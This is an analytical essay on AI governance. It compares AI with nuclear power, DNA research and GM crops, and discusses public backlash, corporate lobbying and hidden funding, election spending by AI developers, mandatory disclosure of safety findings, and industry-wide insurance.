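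Researchers compare AI with nuclear technology especially often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. These works usually justify the comparison by noting that both technologies could cause a catastrophe and have civilian and military uses. But they also note that software is harder to track than uranium, that AI is developing faster than institutions can respond, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. No event has produced agreement about the danger of AI comparable to the agreement about nuclear weapons that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

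Hatz argues that even a poor comparison can be useful, because it can show what to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That is a reason to avoid AI treaties that would lock in one country's lead.

This defence works better for treaties than for domestic politics. Hatz sorts the works into four groups, and only the newest deals with domestic safety regulation. Even that research is mainly about how regulators inspect companies and learn from accidents, so it offers little evidence about what turns voters against an industry.

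The speed of AI development could change how a backlash shapes regulation. Congress passed the car safety law about six months after General Motors apologised to Ralph Nader, and cars changed little in that time. An AI law that takes two years to write may refer to models that nobody uses any more, so rules about how companies test and report are likely to stay relevant longer than rules about particular designs.

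AI also has far more uses than soya or a taxi app. European supermarkets could take GM ingredients off their shelves, but nobody can remove AI from search engines, offices and hospitals in the same way. Many people now depend on AI, so its developers are closer to Uber's position than to Monsanto's. If users behave like Uber's passengers, they will defend their access to AI while asking for it to be safer.

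Rivalry between countries lets AI developers argue, as Uber could not, that strict rules at home would help China. American officials made a similar case for nuclear power in the 1950s. But rivalry is also a reason for rules. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. In this model, spending on safety can even increase the risk by encouraging companies to release immature systems sooner.

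AI developers who warn that their own technology could be catastrophic are doing something similar to what biologists did in 1974. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *We've Been Here Before* how Paul Berg and other researchers called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California drew up safety recommendations, which shaped the federal guidelines. Unlike those biologists, the people warning about AI run companies that are racing to sell it, so listeners can reasonably take their warnings as candour, advertising or an attempt to influence the coming rules. A company that has given such warnings will also find it harder to argue after an accident that nobody could have foreseen it.

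### Is a backlash a correction, a mistake or a side issue?

Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee see a backlash as a correction to excessive business power. Culpepper conceded to Kempf that governments will almost inevitably over-regulate at such moments and that some of the rules will be bad. But he argues that when everyone waits for ideal rules, the side with the most money gets its own version of the ideal. He expects governments to roll back the bad rules once their effects become clear.

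Kempf objected that governments often leave bad rules in place and add new ones. He cited *Abundance*, by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, which blames well-meant regulations for blocking housing and infrastructure. Culpepper replied that those regulations mostly let local groups restrain the government, while he wants the government to be able to restrain companies.

His distinction is useful, but he seems too confident about repeal. Congress did loosen parts of the Dodd-Frank banking law, and Europe is loosening its rules for gene-edited plants, but in both cases a well-organised industry wanted the change. The sex workers who say FOSTA put them in danger have no comparable lobby. Governments seem most likely to drop rules that powerful groups dislike, which aren't necessarily the rules that do the most harm.

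Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argue that public alarm leads governments to make mistakes, because they act on vivid dangers and overlook less visible costs. Critics of the reactions to nuclear power and GM crops make similar arguments, and their best evidence is the deaths from pollution where coal was burned instead of using nuclear power. Local bans on data centres fit this pattern, since they do little about how models behave. Strict rules could also cause harm if customers moved from a careful developer to a careless one abroad. This is a strong argument against bans but a weak one against a duty to report accidents, which would hardly affect what customers pay.

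Developers' political conduct may matter much less than accidents and jobs. The best support on accidents comes from Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). After Three Mile Island, he writes, the owners of American nuclear plants realised that they were "hostages of each other", because one company's accident had damaged them all. He expects AI developers to face the same problem. As for jobs and money, Lundry's survey found that electricity bills were voters' most common worry about data centres. In an October 2026 poll reported by Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, and about two-thirds opposed building new data centres. Opposition that broad can be explained without a lobbying scandal.

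The evidence for this view is strongest on timing. California sued OpenAI after a break-in, and states wrote rules on children's chatbots after several suicides. But a company's conduct can affect how much an accident hurts it. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and bad practices at both companies began to come out in the case. According to Trout, other plant owners then pressed the two companies to settle. The accident was already famous, so those owners evidently thought revelations of misconduct could make things worse.

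### Hiding safety findings

The best-supported lesson from the earlier cases is not to hide safety findings. The Atomic Energy Commission hurt itself more by keeping quiet about its cooling tests than it would have by publishing the results, and silence about a data leak badly hurt Facebook. But we only know about secrets that came out, so we can't tell from these cases how often concealment fails.

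Exposure tends to lead to disclosure rules, which suit this kind of misconduct well. Such rules can also cover late publication, a milder version of the same problem. Trout complains that AI developers have published some safety evaluations only after releasing the models. Even if the results are complete and accurate, they come too late to serve as a warning.

Some findings should stay secret, such as weapon-making instructions that a model produced during a test. Aidinoff and Kaiser accept that nuclear research raised real concerns of this kind. But the United States then made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default, and the system became a way to silence critics. Secrecy can also alert rivals. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that an American journal was publishing much less about nuclear fission and inferred that the research had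 military uses. A sensible compromise would be for AI developers to give the dangerous details to a regulator and tell the public that the model failed the test.

### Endorsing rules in public and opposing them in private

In 2023, OpenAI asked Congress to create a licensing agency while privately urging European officials to weaken their AI law. Research on corporate environmental promises gives some idea of how people react to this kind of inconsistency.

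*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults about either plastic packaging or emissions from imported cars. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, and others read that companies were already reducing the damage voluntarily. The rest read the text about voluntary measures followed by an accusation of greenwashing, or making a company look greener than it is. The accusation lowered people's opinion of the voluntary measures but raised their support for government regulation only modestly. People on the political right were more likely than others to become more supportive.

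Switzerland may be unusual, since it was also the only country where reading about a bank scandal failed to raise support for regulation in both of the *Banklash* experiments. Lobbying against a law one has publicly praised may also anger people more than exaggerating a recycling programme does. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that exposing hypocrisy leads people to demand laws.

Voluntary promises can reduce demand for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less interested in strict government rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. If AI works the same way, a joint safety pledge by all the leading developers could weaken support for a law even if the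 pledge required little of them. The effect could disappear if one large company refused to sign.

Exposing a developer's private lobbying would therefore probably have the most effect when legislators are choosing between a law and a pledge, because it gives them a reason to distrust the pledge. It is less likely to start a movement for a law.

### Groups that hide who pays for them

In 2013 Switzerland voted on a proposal to ban signing bonuses and severance payments for top executives. The country's main business lobby spent 8 million francs opposing it. The advertising agency running its campaign had a student job agency recruit people to comment online under false names, posing as "critical citizens". The lobby said it had nothing to do with this. A journalist exposed the scheme, and the proposal passed with 68% of the vote, though it had already been popular beforehand.

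Lock and Seele (2017), in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, turned this story into an experiment at a German university. Some students read a version with invented names. Others read about a business lobby that worked with a real student association. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the organisation was 2.82 for the fake campaign and 3.58 for the real one. The gap is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations, but only 82 students gave usable answers, and all studied business. Even the real campaign scored below the middle of the scale. Students who thought fake campaigns were common trusted both kinds less, so exposed fakes might also reduce trust in honest groups.

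Astroturfing can work on people who, unlike these students, don't know about the deception. In an experiment on climate change, people who used the websites of fake citizens' groups became less certain about the causes of global warming than people who used real groups' websites. But the sociologist Edward Walker, who studied the consultants that companies hire to mobilise the public, finds in *Grassroots for Hire* that astroturfing is often ineffective. Both findings could be right, because making a reader doubtful is easier than winning a political fight.

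Hiding a donor is less deceptive than inventing citizens, but it can also reduce trust. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, a 2013 experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky, used a real advertisement from Missouri's 2010 Senate race and had 1,213 participants (Raw Story, 2013). The attacked candidate gained when viewers learned who was paying for the advertisement, which a loss of trust would explain. Telling viewers that a group keeps its donors secret can also damage the group's credibility.

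However, few voters may ever learn that a donor was hidden. The American food industry hid its donors in Washington State and still won the vote on GM labels. Secrecy about data centres is easier to notice because they are built where people live. Culpepper, who is surveying American opinion on AI with Jane Gingrich, told Kempf that people hate the confidentiality agreements that sometimes keep residents from learning who is behind a project.

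If hidden funding does cause a backlash, the backlash will probably lead to stricter disclosure rules for donors and land deals. Those rules would make politics more honest without making any AI model safer.

### Open election spending

Companies have often spent openly on politics without being punished for it, as food companies did in California and the crypto industry did after FTX. Uber and Lyft's defeat in Austin is the best evidence that open spending can backfire. Because of the Democratic wave, the 2026 elections can't settle whether it backfires for AI developers.

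Polls suggest that voters dislike AI money in campaigns. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a survey in which voters viewed AI money more negatively than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. But people who object to a donation in a poll may still vote for their usual party.

Donors may react more strongly than voters. By the end of June 2026, Public First Action, the non-profit in the network that supports AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million came in the last ten days, which included the New York primary that Alex Bores lost. The group's organisers attributed the surge to anger at pro-AI super PACs. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the timing is consistent with their explanation.

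Election spending is most likely to affect safety rules by changing which bills legislators dare to propose, largely regardless of the bills' merits.

### Can a company pay for regulation without looking manipulative?

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, in two equal donations in February and July 2026. The group is tied to three super PACs that back candidates who support safeguards, according to Axios. Someone who believes that AI companies are buying influence could easily see these donations as another example. Culpepper told Kempf that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulation "on his terms".

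Anthropic (2026) replies that its donations are only for public education and policy work, and that the group can't use them to influence any candidate's election. The distinction is easy to miss, and in February Reuters described the first donation as money to back candidates who support regulation.

Anthropic also defends the purpose of the money. In February it said that AI companies have a responsibility to make sure the technology serves the public good and "not just their own interests". In July it said it was trying to "raise the salience" of the debate. Raising salience is the opposite of quiet politics, which is some evidence of sincerity, though a company also gains from attention if it expects the public to prefer its version of the rules. Another defence is that staying out would leave the debate to companies that want lighter rules.

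Voters may not make these distinctions. In a later experiment with a fictional attack advertisement, disclosing the donors weakened the ad's effect, and groups with many small donors did no better than those with a few large ones. People apparently discounted messages paid for with outside money in general. If so, a company that spends money to support regulation shouldn't expect voters to see it as an exception.

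Announcing its donations protects Anthropic from the charge of hiding them. But American law doesn't require non-profits like Public First Action to name their donors, and Anthropic's February donation was at most a quarter of what the group had raised by June. Naming its other large donors would do the group little harm and would be consistent with its aim of making AI companies more open.

A better test of whether a company wants good rules is whether it supports provisions that would go against its own interests. Anthropic's record on this is mixed, since it asked California to weaken SB 1047 but supported SB 53.

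### Rules that make everyone disclose

A company can publish its safety findings voluntarily, but competition gives it a reason not to. Suppose revealing a bad test result would cost a developer $50 million in delayed sales, while hiding it carries a 10% chance of a scandal that costs the developer $400 million. The expected cost of hiding the result is $40 million, so hiding it looks cheaper. But suppose the scandal would also cost each of four competitors $400 million, because the public blames the whole industry. The expected cost to all five is then 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million, which is four times the cost of revealing the result. All five companies could be better off under a law that made everyone disclose, even though each would rather keep its own bad results secret.

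This is Trout's problem of shared reputation, and it helps explain why a developer might sincerely want a law that requires what it doesn't do voluntarily. Such a law also keeps a careful company from losing customers to a secretive one.

Disclosure has a fairly good record with the public. Labels on GM food didn't frighten people in Vermont as the industry had feared they would. Scrutiny went further in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the mayor opened a public hearing on DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 1976, on the evening the federal guidelines for such research came out. A city review board met in public twice a week that autumn, and the researchers faced a complete ban if the board couldn't agree on rules. In February 1977 the city council unanimously adopted an ordinance that added a local safety committee and regular inspections to the federal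 requirements.

Cambridge soon became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser give the public process much of the credit, because it built trust and gave researchers clear rules. The two universities would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the stricter rules evidently didn't drive them away.

An AI disclosure law needs to define what companies must report. California's law, for example, may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Hatz cites work by Ortega, who recommends that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. But if companies write their own definitions, they may leave out the most embarrassing events, so a regulator should set at least a minimum.

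Disclosure still lets the company decide whether a risk is acceptable. Wasil and colleagues, whom Hatz also cites, propose a stricter approach from nuclear regulation called "affirmative safety", in which a developer must show that certain risks are below a set limit. That would do more to prevent harm, but somebody would have to choose the limit and find a reliable way to measure the risk.

### When a company's reputation and public safety conflict

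The settlement of the Three Mile Island lawsuit helped the nuclear industry's reputation but kept information about bad practices from coming out. A joint pledge by AI developers could have a similar effect if it reassured people enough to stall a stronger law. Withdrawing from election campaigns might also make a company look better without changing how it tests its models.

Some useful steps would bring a company little credit. Independent audits could catch problems that a developer had missed or ignored, but few voters would notice that a company had lobbied for audits. Reporting an accident promptly helps other developers avoid similar ones, but the company that does so gets bad headlines and perhaps a lawsuit.

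Insurance might reduce this conflict. Trout describes how the owners of American nuclear plants jointly own an insurer, which covers only members of the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The inspections affect what each owner pays for coverage, so a badly run plant costs its owner money even if the public never hears about it. Trout proposes requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they jointly own. Each would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so have a reason to insist on careful inspections.

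Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea. Insurers would also struggle to price catastrophes that have never happened. Three Mile Island's operator had liability insurance from a conventional insurer, which didn't prevent the accident. Trout thinks owners who insure each other have a stronger incentive to be strict. But he also emphasises that the nuclear industry's self-policing depends on a government regulator that can take away an operator's licence, and no American regulator has that power over AI developers.
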